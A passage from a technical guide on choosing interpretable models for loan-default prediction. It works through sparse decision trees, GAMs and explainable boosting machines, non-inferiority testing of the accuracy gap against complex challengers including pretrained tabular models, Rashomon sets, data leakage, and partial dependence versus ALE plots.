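|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant every loan | 1 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.540 |
| Ask about past default only | 2 | 0.275 | 0.295 | 0.355 |
| The three-question tree | 4 | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.360 |

With the lower penalty per leaf, no tree built from these three yes-or-no inputs beats the one ifan found. With the higher penalty, the tree with only the question about past default is best, because two more leaves add 0.08 in penalties and reduce the loss by only 0.075.

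The choice of error measure matters as much as the penalty for each leaf. The three-question tree and the policy of granting every loan both misclassify 20 loans in 100, so under the plain error rate the policy scores better because it has only one leaf. Lin and colleagues extended the method to balanced accuracy, weighted accuracy and AUC for data like these, in which one outcome is rare. The lender should optimize the tree for the measure in its requirements record.

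Later work keeps the same basic objective. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) also penalizes each leaf. *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) penalizes each question instead. The two approaches are equivalent when every question carries the same penalty, because a tree with yes-or-no questions always has one more leaf than it has questions. But the 2026 paper also allows the penalty to depend on which input a question uses. A lender could set a higher penalty for a question about income, which officers have to verify, than for one about past defaults, which they can look up.

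The search is hard because the number of possible trees grows very quickly with the number of inputs and cut-offs. For each partly built tree, GOSDT calculates the lowest total that any completion could reach. If that is no better than the best tree found so far, the program discards the partial tree and all its possible completions. Analysts also save time by considering fewer cut-offs, but Lin and colleagues show that a common way of doing this can exclude the best tree. In their example, it lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. In 2021, *Interpretable Machine Learning* put the practical limit for such methods at thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs for an answer within about ten minutes.

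The lender mostly gets a smaller tree for this effort. On a standard test problem, *Interpretable Machine Learning* shows a greedy tree with 16 leaves beside an optimal one with nine. Billa and colleagues also found that GOSDT's trees were much smaller than ordinary ones across their datasets. The ordinary trees predicted slightly better, which is possible because a tree that is provably best on the training data may not be best on new cases.

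### Fitting a GAM or an explainable boosting machine

A tree treats someone with £1,999 in savings quite differently from someone with £2,001. The curves of a GAM can avoid such jumps. Adding pairs of inputs extends the GAM formula to

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k),$$

where the curves $f_j$ are as before and each $f_{jk}$ is a surface that the analyst can draw as a coloured map. Most of the possible pairs add nothing, and the analyst can leave them out.

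The explainable boosting machine fits these curves in many small rounds:

1. It starts by giving every applicant the same risk, here 20%. The remaining error is 0.8 for each defaulter and −0.2 for each repayer.
2. It takes one input, say savings, and fits a very small tree to those errors using that input alone. Among applicants with less than £2,000, the average error is +0.19, so the 20% estimate was too low for them. Among the others it is −0.10.
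3. It adds a small fraction of these averages, perhaps a hundredth, to the savings curve.
4. It recalculates the errors and moves on to the next input. After the last input it returns to the first, and it repeats the cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

Because each small tree uses only one input, the program can add together all the trees for savings and plot them as a single curve. If savings and income carry much of the same information, one large step on savings would attribute nearly all of their shared effect to savings before the program fitted income. Taking small steps divides that effect between the two curves.

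The program then holds the curves fixed, looks for the pairs of inputs that would best reduce the remaining errors, and fits a surface to each of the most promising pairs in the same gradual way. In the lender's data, savings and tenure are a candidate pair. Among applicants with no past default, the default rate was 3% for those with good savings and long tenure, 8% for those with low savings alone, 11% for those with short tenure alone, and 50% for those with both. Adding the two separate effects on the log-odds scale predicts only 27% for the last group. A surface for savings and tenure together could capture the difference, but that group has only eight loans, which is too few to trust.

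### Adding complexity in steps

A team can try these models in order of complexity before it considers a black box. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, recommend starting with linear regression or decision trees and then moving gradually towards more complex models through GAMs. They suggest fitting GAMs by component-wise boosting, which works in small rounds like the EBM but updates only the most useful input in each round. Stopping early leaves many inputs out of the model. Running longer adds more inputs, then curves, then interactions between pairs of inputs, so the analyst can see how much each increase in complexity helps. Molnar and colleagues would accept a more complex model only if the gain is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, and they leave the practitioner to judge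 whether it is large enough.

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, turn this idea into mathematics. They start from the observation that people read a model piece by piece: a regression one weight at a time, a tree one question at a time. A *step* is one such change, and a *path* is a series of steps from a base model, such as an empty tree, to the final one. If $c(m_k)$ is the error of the model after step $k$, the interpretability loss of a path with $K$ steps is

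$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^k c(m_k).$$

A lower loss means a more interpretable path, and a model's loss is the loss of its best path. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much weight each step gets. When $\gamma$ is very large, the shortest path is best, which gives the familiar rule that fewer terms are better. When $\gamma$ is close to zero, the first steps matter most, so the best path is one whose early models are already accurate.

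Their companion paper, *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (2019), has an example small enough to work through. A regression predicts a child's age from height and weight, both on a standardised scale:

$$\text{age} = 2.12 \cdot \text{height} - 0.94 \cdot \text{weight}.$$

Here are three paths to this model from a base model with both weights at zero and an error of 2.04:

| Path | Error after each step | Loss at γ = 1 | Loss at γ = 2 |
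|---|---|---|---|
| Height, then weight | 1.13, 0.25 | 1.38 | 3.26 |
| Weight, then height | 4.74, 0.25 | 4.99 | 10.48 |
| Height at 1.70, then weight, then height corrected to 2.12 | 0.60, 0.43, 0.25 | 1.28 | 4.92 |

The loss for the first path at $\gamma = 2$ is 2 × 1.13 + 4 × 0.25 = 3.26. Starting with weight is worst at either setting, because its first model predicts that heavier children are younger and has more than twice the error of the base model. The choice between the other two paths depends on $\gamma$. The three-step path is better for someone who wants every intermediate model to be reasonable, and the two-step path for someone who wants the shortest explanation.

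The lender can use the same idea to measure how much each question in its tree improves balanced accuracy. Granting every loan has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Asking about past defaults raises it to 72.5%, adding savings raises it to 75%, and adding tenure raises it to 80%. An analyst who stopped after the 2.5-point gain from savings would have missed the five-point gain from tenure.

Bertsimas and colleagues found something similar in data on test scores in Californian schools. Their starting model used only the share of pupils with subsidised lunches and had an error of 0.122. Adding average district income left the error unchanged. Correcting the weight on lunches to allow for income then reduced it to 0.117, adding the share of pupils learning English to 0.099, and adding spending per pupil to 0.097. The best possible regression on all ten inputs had an error of 0.095. Adding income didn't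 reduce the error by itself but made the later reductions possible, so it is better to plot the error along the whole sequence of models before deciding where to stop.

The formula measures interpretability only through the errors along the path, not by whether an officer understands the inputs or finds one question harder to apply than another. Its most practical part is the list of errors at each step, which a team can draw up without choosing a $\gamma$. The team should calculate those errors by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, because almost any added term improves the fit to the data used to build the model. The team should also keep the lender's latest six months of loans out of this work, because using them to choose the simple model would bias the final comparison with the complex models in its favor.

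### Trying several kinds

The benchmark by Billa and colleagues is the best evidence on how many kinds of simple model a team should try. They used 137 datasets for predicting a quantity and 79 for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. They tested nine methods on the first group and seven on the second, for a total of 16, with four kinds of method appearing in both lists. They tuned every method separately on every dataset, and limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six questions so that people could still read them.

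In the ranking for predicting quantities, the EBM came first, followed by a second group of symbolic regression (the formula-searching method), IGANN and polynomial regression. A team can also use a dataset's characteristics to predict fairly well which method will perform best. For example, linear models perform relatively poorly when the relationships are far from straight lines.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM did slightly better than the other models, naive Bayes (a simple method that treats the inputs as independent) did badly, and the rest had overlapping results. The researchers tried to predict which model would do best from the number of cases, the number of inputs, the balance between the two outcomes and several measures of how far the outcomes overlap, but almost none of these helped. The only clear pattern was that logistic regression did relatively better, and ordinary trees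 relatively worse, when a single input separated the outcomes well. The results of Phillips and colleagues also vary by dataset. Logistic regression beat the fast-and-frugal tree by 0.93 to 0.84 on hearing disorders, but lost to it by 0.67 to 0.74 on yeast proteins.

The lender should therefore fit at least a fast-and-frugal tree, a sparse tree, a logistic regression and an EBM, and compare them on the same splits of the data, because it can't choose its simple model from a ranking. The EBM's small lead justifies including it but not skipping the others, especially since Billa and colleagues did not measure how easy the models were to read.

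The main drawback of doing this is longer training. GOSDT took roughly a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary tree, and IGANN took longer still. Billa and colleagues call this an "interpretability tax". The extra time could matter to a company that retrains thousands of models every night. But they capped each final training run at five minutes, and a lender that refits one model a year will hardly notice the difference.

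### Signs of a bad simple model

A simple model can score well and still be a poor choice, and some of the warning signs don't appear in its accuracy.

The first check is whether the model changes when the data change slightly. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, fitted each type of model 50 times on overlapping parts of ten datasets and compared the inputs each version used. Trees varied the most, while linear models varied the least but were also the least accurate. Any two training sets from the same round shared eight-ninths of their cases, so trees built from entirely separate samples would probably differ even more.

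The lender can run the same check by refitting its tree on 100 random samples of past loans. If one version uses past defaults, savings and tenure, and another uses past defaults, savings and income, they share two of the four inputs that appear in either, so their similarity (the Jaccard coefficient) is 0.5. FFTrees has a function that does this and counts how often each input appears. In Phillips and colleagues' heart disease example, the three inputs in the final tree were also the three most common across 100 refitted trees, which gives some reassurance about the choice of inputs.

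Guidotti and Ruggieri note that changing a model's inputs doesn't always change its predictions, because two inputs may carry the same information. So the lender should also count the applicants whose verdicts change between versions of the tree. If few do, the lender has several trees of similar quality and can let its officers help choose among them. If many do, the tree is fitting noise, and the lender should ask fewer questions or collect more data.

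Correlated inputs can give a coefficient the wrong sign, as in Lipton's flu example. In the regression on children's ages, height and weight have a correlation of 0.9, so the coefficient of −0.94 for weight describes the effect of extra weight at a given height. The model predicts well, but an officer who read a similar coefficient on savings would conclude that saving money makes people riskier. A coefficient that changes a lot when another input is added or removed also suggests this problem. The analyst can drop one of the two inputs, combine them into one, such as savings as a share of income, or require the curve to move in only one direction. Each of these may slightly reduce accuracy, and the analyst should measure the loss.

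Finally, a GAM, like a tree, can grow too large to read. By default, the EBM in Koike's comparison could include five times as many pairs as inputs, which for the bicycle data means 13 curves and up to 65 surfaces. Even on the much smaller Titanic dataset, with pairs limited to half the number of inputs, Koike found too many plots to take in together, and found the curves for age and fare too jagged to show a trend. Koike's own model allows only smooth surfaces with a single peak or valley. With 15 of them, its error on the bicycle data was 66, compared with 49 for the full EBM and 100 for the EBM without pairs. The lender's record gives an officer two minutes to follow a verdict, which is probably too short for 15 surfaces, so the lender should limit the number of terms before comparing accuracy.

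## Measuring what a complex model would add

The lender now has a simple model that an officer can follow in two minutes. To find out how much accuracy it gives up by using that model, it compares the model with a complex challenger, in four steps:

1. Train a strong challenger on the same past loans as the simple model.
2. Tune both models with equal effort.
3. Score both on the same held-out loans.
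4. Report the accuracy gap together with its uncertainty.

### A strong challenger and equal effort

A weak challenger makes the simple model look better than it is, so the lender's record lists two kinds of challenger, an ensemble of trees and a pretrained model for tabular data. Even with strong challengers, the comparison is misleading if the analyst tunes one model and leaves the other at its default settings.

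The TabArena benchmark shows how much tuning matters. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tested up to 201 settings of each model that can be tuned, and chose among them by cross-validation within the training data. They rate models on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points means that one model should beat the other in ten comparisons out of eleven. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the ratings from October 2026, which put XGBoost ahead of the explainable boosting machine (EBM) by these amounts:

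| | EBM at default settings | EBM tuned |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost at default settings | 18 points | −11 points |
| XGBoost tuned | 145 points | 116 points |

A team would overstate XGBoost's lead over the EBM by a quarter if it tuned only XGBoost, and would conclude that the EBM was better if it tuned only the EBM.

Equal effort also applies to the analyst's work on the data. If she builds a new input for the simple model, such as savings as a share of income, the challenger should get it too. Because the lender measures balanced accuracy, she should choose both models' cut-offs on the training data.

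### Nested cross-validation

Tuning creates a bias of its own if the analyst scores a model on the same cases she used to choose its settings. Suppose she tries eight sizes of tree and 200 settings of a forest, all with a true balanced accuracy of 72%, and each measurement has a random error of about one point. By luck alone, the best tree will score about 73.4% and the best forest about 74.7%. She would report a gap of 1.3 points where none exists. (This treats the errors as independent. In practice they are correlated, because every setting meets the same loans, so the bias is smaller.)

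Molnar and colleagues therefore consider nested resampling necessary whenever an analyst tunes or selects models by computer. In nested cross-validation, one round of splitting sits inside another:

1. Divide the loans into five parts and set one aside.
2. Use cross-validation within the other four parts to choose each model's settings and cut-off.
3. Refit both models on all four parts, score them on the part set aside, and record the gap.
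4. Do the same with each of the other parts set aside in turn, and average the five gaps.

Each round measures the gap on loans that were not used to choose the settings. The lender has enough data to use its latest six months as a single outer test set, which is simpler. Nested cross-validation is more useful when data are scarce, because it tests on every case.

Analysts with little data often repeat the whole procedure with new random splits, which does make the average gap steadier. The mistake is to treat the results as independent. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their cases, and a repeat uses the same cases again. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap across $J$ splits, the usual standard error is $s/\sqrt{J}$, which shrinks towards zero as the computer makes more splits, even though nobody has collected another loan. The corrected resampled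 t-test adds a term for the overlap:

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}.$$

Suppose ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation give 100 gaps, with a mean of 1.2 points and a standard deviation of 2. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.2 and a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.6 points. The corrected formula gives a standard error of 0.7 and an interval from about −0.2 to 2.6. With a margin of two points, using the usual formula would change the conclusion, because only its interval lies entirely below the margin.

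### The one-standard-error rule

Cross-validation also helps the analyst decide how large the simple model should be. Under the one-standard-error rule, she chooses the smallest model that scores within one standard error of the best one. Suppose a tree with eight leaves has the best balanced accuracy, 72.9%, with a standard error of 0.6 points. A tree with six leaves scores 72.5%, and one with four scores 71.4%. The analyst chooses six leaves because that is the smallest tree scoring above 72.3%, which is one standard error below the best score.

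This rule is sensible for choosing among sizes of tree, where the choice matters little, but it is a poor way to choose between the tree and a black box, because its tolerance depends on the amount of data and ignores what an error costs. With very few loans, the standard error might be three points, and a lender following the rule would keep a simple model that was three points worse. With a million loans, the lender might reject one that was a tenth of a point worse. The lender needs to compare the gap between the models with the margin it wrote down in advance.

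### Testing the gap against the margin

Suppose the latest six months contain 8,000 loans with known outcomes, and the final test gives a balanced accuracy of 72.8% for the simple model and 74.0% for the challenger. The models usually agree, so the gap comes entirely from the loans on which only one of them is right:

| | Only the challenger is right | Only the simple model is right | All loans |
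|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower defaulted | 37 | 21 | 800 |
| Borrower repaid | 250 | 221 | 7,200 |

The challenger catches 16 more defaulters, which adds 2.0 points of sensitivity, and correctly accepts 29 more repayers, which adds 0.4 points of specificity. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 1.2 points higher, the mean of the two gains.

The same counts give the uncertainty. For each row, the standard error is roughly the square root of the number of disagreements, divided by the number of loans: √58 / 800, or 0.95 points, for sensitivity, and √471 / 7,200, or 0.30 points, for specificity. The standard error of the gap is then

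$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.95^2 + 0.30^2} \approx 0.5 \text{ points}.$$

Testing the models on the same held-out cases keeps differences between borrowers from adding noise to the comparison. If the lender had used two different sets of 8,000 loans, the standard error would have been about 1.2 points.

A *non-inferiority test*, the method medical researchers use for cheaper or milder treatments, starts from the assumption that the simple model is unacceptably worse. The lender keeps the simple model only if the data rule this out, which means that the upper limit of the 95% interval must lie below the margin:

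$$\text{gap} + 1.96 \times \text{SE} < \text{margin}.$$

Here the interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.2 points. Its upper end is above the lender's margin of 2.0 points, so the simple model fails. It would have passed with a margin of 2.5, but the lender cannot change the margin after seeing the result.

People often confuse this test with the more familiar one for a significant difference, in which the analyst checks whether the interval includes zero. The two can give opposite answers. Keep the gap at 1.2 points and change only the size of the test set:

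| Loans in the test set | 95% interval for the gap | Significant difference? | Shown to be within 2.0 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.6 to 4.0 | No | No |
| 8,000 | 0.2 to 2.2 | Yes | No |
| 50,000 | 0.8 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |

With 1,000 loans, a supporter of the simple model could truthfully report "no significant difference", even though the data are compatible with a loss of four points. With 50,000 loans, the difference is significant, but the lender can be confident that it is small enough to accept. A team that relied on the significance test would have kept the simple model with the smaller sample, when it was less certain how large the loss was.

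The gap may still be within the margin even though the simple model failed the non-inferiority test, since the best estimate is 1.2 points. To show that the black box is better by more than the margin, the lender would need the lower limit of the interval to be above 2.0, and it is only 0.2. Someone who treats black boxes as a last resort, as Rudin does, would want that stricter result before escalating, while a reliabilist would see no reason to favour the simple model. According to its record, the lender can use a black box only if the gap is above the margin after an attempt to close it. For now, it cannot escalate, but it has not shown that the simple model is good enough either. It could test on more loans, and if the gap stayed at 1.2 points, about 12,000 loans would bring the upper limit down to 2.0. That would take roughly three more months. The lender should fix the size of the second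 test beforehand, since a team that keeps testing until it gets a pass will eventually get one by luck.

### How large the gap usually is

About twenty years ago, the statistician David Hand compared simple and complex classifiers on a well-known public collection of datasets. According to Molnar and colleagues, he found that the simple ones often achieved more than 90% of the complex ones' predictive power. But the remaining difference can still matter. If predictive power means improvement over guessing, the lender's simple model had 95% of the challenger's (22.8 of 24.0 points) and still failed the test.

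*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 datasets, using 68,500 model runs to search for good settings. It concludes that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This is good evidence against assuming that an interpretable model must perform worse, but the gap could still be large on a particular lender's data.

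*Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* compared GAMs with black boxes at predicting death and length of stay from intensive-care records. The GAMs' area under the curve was 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points lower. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes even logistic regression as often hard to beat on tabular data after minor preparation, citing a 2019 review of clinical prediction by Christodoulou and colleagues. Molnar and colleagues mention a study of abnormal fetal growth in which random forests, boosting and neural networks failed to outperform logistic regression. However, they chose their examples to show that simple models can compete, so the list is weak evidence of how often simple models succeed.

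### Whether pretrained models have widened the gap

Most of this evidence predates the strongest pretrained models for tables, which now lead the benchmarks. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network from Google Research with about 400 million parameters, trained only on synthetic tables. Its typical error was lower than a tuned conventional neural network's by 18% on TabArena's 38 classification datasets and by 4% on its 13 regression datasets. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the best version of its model won 96% of comparisons on TabArena against the strongest model that was not pretrained.

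Neither figure involves a readable model. The October 2026 ratings in *TabAbax* do include some. For the classification datasets they give:

| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Pretrained | 1,929 | 4.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained | 1,845 | 9.2% |
| TabFM | Pretrained | 1,778 | 7.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned | Ensemble of trees | 1,391 | 19.2% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Ensemble of trees | 1,340 | 20.5% |
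| EBM, tuned | GAM with pairs | 1,268 | 22.7% |
| Linear, tuned | Logistic regression | 1,027 | 33.1% |

The Elo ratings imply that the EBM should lose to CatBoost in about 67% of comparisons and to TabPFN-3.5 in about 97%. The size of these losses, which Elo ignores, can be measured with *improvability*. This is the share of a model's error that would disappear if the analyst switched to the best model for each dataset, averaged over the datasets.

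These figures are easier to compare with a margin if we roughly convert them to differences in AUC. Suppose an EBM has an AUC of 0.80, which is 0.20 short of a perfect score. The improvability figures suggest that CatBoost would cut this error by about 4%, TabPFN-3.5 by about 15% and LimiX-2 by about 19%, raising the AUC to about 0.81, 0.83 and 0.84 respectively. By this estimate, pretrained models have widened the gap between a good GAM and the best black box on this benchmark from about 0.01 to about 0.04. The calculation divides one average by another, so it is only a guide to the scale, and the effect on a single dataset could be much larger or close to zero.

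Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) support the general result with a second benchmark, *TABRELIBENCH*. They tested 11 pretrained models on 160 classification datasets, and all 11 ranked ahead of XGBoost and the other conventional models on accuracy. But the order among the pretrained models differed between the two benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues think developers may have fitted their models too closely to TabArena, although the benchmarks also use different datasets and methods. The top model on a leaderboard may therefore not be the best one for the lender's loans.

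There are also reasons to expect a smaller lead in lending. TabArena uses random splits, but a lender predicts future loans from past ones. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes splits by time and by group. In a group split, the model is tested on, for example, a hospital or country absent from its training data. The pretrained models available at the time did well on small tables but did worse than conventional ones on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. *TabPFN-3.5* reports that its model narrows these gaps, but tuned neural networks still lead on the grouped, time-ordered and large datasets. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, however, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of these networks on grouped and time-ordered data.

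Noise may matter too. Like TabFM, the model in *TabAbax* learned from synthetic tables, and its developers removed tables whose outcomes were too hard to predict. They warn that it may therefore do less well on real data with a weak signal. Loan default data has a weak signal. A lender in late 2026 should still include a pretrained challenger, because leaving it out could hide a gap of several points, but the lender has to measure that gap on its own loans.

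### The Rashomon set

If the gap is too large, the analyst can search for a better simple model, but the search may take weeks, and a better one may not exist. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) presents an argument about when a simple and accurate model is likely to exist. The argument builds on the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes.

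Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, such as all trees with up to eight leaves, let $\hat{L}(f)$ be the error of model $f$ on the training data, and let $\hat{f}$ be the model in the class with the lowest error. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a tolerance $\theta$ of the lowest:

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}.$$

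The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the model class that belongs to the Rashomon set. In the earlier example with 100 loans, the four possible fast-and-frugal trees had balanced accuracies of 70%, 80%, 71% and 62%. With a tolerance of ten points, three of them are in the set and the ratio is 0.75. With a tolerance of five points, only the best one is. The tolerance resembles the lender's margin, except that it applies to errors on the training data rather than on unseen loans.

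Suppose a complex class of models contains a simpler class, as the class of all linear models contains those with only a few whole-number weights. Suppose also that every complex model has a simple model close to it that makes similar predictions. If the complex class has a large Rashomon set, that set can hold a whole neighbourhood of good models, which will include a simple one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) extends this argument to show that if several separate neighbourhoods fit inside the Rashomon set, the set contains at least that many simple models.

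Semenova and colleagues also work through an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are nearly as good as the best, a sample of 526 is enough to be 99% sure that the best simple model will perform about as well as the best complex one. If only 0.1% are nearly as good, the sample must contain 5,156.

Measuring a Rashomon set directly is difficult, but good performance by many different algorithms, at about the same level and without overfitting, suggests that the set is large. Semenova and colleagues recommend running several standard algorithms first, because this takes much less computation than searching for an optimal sparse tree. If logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network all score about 74%, it is probably worth searching for a readable model with the same score.

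The other sign is noise in the outcomes. Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes only because one later loses her job, which no model could have predicted from those records. A very flexible model fits such accidents and then does badly on new cases, so an analyst who checks her models on held-out data will move to a simpler class. A larger fraction of models in that class are about equally good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) uses this to explain why simpler models often suit noisier data, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) treats noise as the cause of the Rashomon effect.

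The argument explains a lot about why simple models do well in credit and medicine, but its guarantee is limited. It depends on models' true errors on all future cases, which nobody can observe, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only the existence of a good simple model, which can still be very hard to find. "Simple" here means that the model belongs to a smaller class, so an officer may still be unable to read it. Similar scores are also weak evidence if all the algorithms missed the same pattern. Pretrained models have a wide lead on TabArena, but an analyst who compared only XGBoost, CatBoost and an EBM would have seen similar scores on many of those datasets and might have concluded that there was nothing more to gain.

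The argument fails when few models fit well. Suppose an outcome depends only on whether an odd number of eight yes-or-no inputs are true. No single input or pair of inputs helps predict the outcome, so a GAM does no better than guessing, and a tree needs 256 leaves to fit it. Real tabular data is rarely this extreme, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose performance where interactions among many inputs dominate.

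Images and text raise the same problem, because a single pixel or letter means almost nothing without the others. A short decision tree that tests pixels will not recognise a tumour. *Interpretable Machine Learning* accepts that neural networks have the advantage on such data, but argues that some specially designed networks are interpretable without losing accuracy. Some of these, for example, compare parts of an image with known cases. This is a looser sense of interpretable than being able to follow every step from inputs to output.

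### Errors that distort the gap

The lender can follow all four steps and still get the wrong gap if the test data are flawed or if it uses them incorrectly.

One common error is to try many challengers on the same test set and report the best. If 20 challengers were exactly as good as the simple model, and each measured gap had an independent error of 0.5 points, the best would appear to be ahead by about 0.9 points. The lender should choose a single challenger by cross-validation and use the test set once. The simple model should be chosen the same way, because picking the best of 20 trees on the test set would make the measured gap too small.

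A second error is *leakage*, where the training data contain information that the model will not have when it is used. The lender's records might include the number of reminder letters sent to each borrower, which predicts default well because the lender sends them after missed payments. Leakage can also occur when the same customer appears in both the training and the test data, or when the analyst selects inputs using all the loans before splitting them. Both models may gain from a leak, but a complex model can reconstruct it from several columns that look harmless, so leakage often exaggerates the complex model's advantage. Leaks are easier to spot in a readable model, because an officer who saw a question about reminder letters would object. Public benchmarks have also had leaks. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept only 51, rejecting others for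 reasons that included leaks, duplicates and tasks that did not involve real prediction.

The third error is a test set that differs from the cases the model will be used on. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two analysts with the same records of card payments. One looks for fraud among past payments, so a random split suits her. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he has to train on earlier payments and test on later ones. If he used a random split, he would overestimate the performance of any model that uses information from the future. The lender also needs to predict future cases, so its record correctly reserves the latest six months for testing.

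Easy cases in a test set can also distort results. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a model for selecting embryos in fertility treatment whose reported AUC was too high because the test set included many easy cases. In lending, easy cases could hide a gap between the interpretable model and the complex one, since both get them right.

The lender also knows the outcomes only of loans it granted, and no way of splitting the data can fix that. Its old scorecard refused most applicants with low savings and short tenure, so the test contains few of them, although the new model will have to decide on them all. If the two models differ mainly on those applicants, the measured difference of 1.2 points could be badly wrong in either direction. The lender can check how often the models disagree about applicants it refused in the past. If they disagree much more often about those applicants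 than about the granted loans, the lender should treat the 1.2 points as an estimate for the granted group only, and consider granting a small random sample of the disputed applications to find out which model is right.

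## Using a complex model to improve the simple one

The lender's challenger leads its simple model by 1.2 points, and the lender must try to close that gap before escalating. The challenger is a good place to look for an improvement. If it predicts better, it probably uses a pattern that the simple model lacks, and a small part of that pattern may account for most of the lead. An analyst can look for the pattern, and a person can decide whether to add it to the simple model. If it is added, the lender would have a slightly larger model that its officers can still read.

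Gadzinski and Castello did this with the 4,445 UK loans described earlier. Their study is the most complete example of this step, but it is weaker evidence for the procedure than it appears from the headline figures.

### The procedure in the loan study

The data contained 13 inputs per loan, and 29% of the borrowers defaulted. Gadzinski and Castello fitted their five-question tree with the ifan algorithm to 80% of the loans, keeping 20% for testing. They then took these steps:

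1. They trained ten neural networks on the five inputs that the tree used. Training pulled each network towards a different random set of starting weights, so the ten should disagree most where the data give little guidance.
2. They plotted how each network's predicted risk changed with each input, and how the average prediction of the ten changed with pairs of inputs.
3. They read the plots and decided how to change the tree, allowing at most one extra branch per question.
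4. They compared the old and new trees with several other models.

Limiting the networks to the tree's five inputs kept the task small, but the plots could then never show a useful input that the tree had left out. The eight unused inputs did contain some useful information, since the networks' accuracy was 77.1% with five inputs and 78.8% with all 13.

### Two ways to plot what a black box does

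To find the value of a partial dependence plot at ten years in the job, the analyst sets tenure to ten years for every applicant, leaves the other inputs alone, runs the model on the altered records and averages the results:

$$\widehat{PD}_j(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, x_{i,\setminus j}),$$

where $f$ is the model and $x_{i,\setminus j}$ stands for all of applicant $i$'s inputs except input $j$. Repeating this for other tenures gives the whole curve.

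The method misleads when inputs are correlated. To calculate the plot's value at a tenure of 30 years, it sets every applicant's tenure to 30 years, even for those aged 22. No real case resembles a 22-year-old with 30 years in the job, so the model's prediction is little more than a guess, and the plot averages that guess with the other predictions. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages in Portugal, warns of the same combination of long tenure and young age.

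Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) plots to avoid this problem. They use only small changes to real cases:

1. Divide the range of tenure into intervals that contain equal numbers of applicants.
2. For each applicant in an interval, run the model with tenure at the lower end and again at the upper end, and take the difference.
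3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the shortest tenure to the one of interest, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

In symbols,

$$\widehat{ALE}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in N_k} \left[ f(z_k, x_{i,\setminus j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,\setminus j}) \right] - c,$$

where interval $k$ runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$ and holds the $n_k$ applicants in $N_k$, $k(x)$ is the interval containing $x$, and $c$ is the shift. Suppose that moving from zero to two years lowers the predicted risk by four points on average, among applicants whose tenure is in that range. Moving from two to five years lowers it by three points among applicants in the next range. The curve then falls by seven points between zero and five years. Each applicant's age is the same in both runs, so the difference does not pick up the effect of age. A simpler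 plot, which averages the predictions for people who really have each tenure, would attribute part of that effect to tenure.

Apley tested the plots on 200 artificial cases with two closely correlated inputs and an outcome equal to $x_1 + x_2^2$. For a tree with 100 leaves, the partial dependence plot was far too high at small values of $x_1$ because it relied on predictions in a region with no data. The ALE plot stayed close to the true straight line. Apley then added noise and fitted neural networks to 50 new datasets. The ALE plots were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to be much use.

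Neither plot is reliable when the effect of one input depends strongly on another. If a model multiplies two correlated inputs, the partial dependence plot for each is flat and the ALE plot is a U-shaped curve. Both calculations are correct, but neither curve describes how the model works. Apley advises against reading single-input plots in isolation in such cases. ALE plots also need plenty of data, because each average uses only the cases in one interval. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in simulations in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*. They also found that making either kind of plot from the training data causes negligible bias, so the lender can use the training loans and doesn't need the test loans at this stage.

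### What the networks suggested

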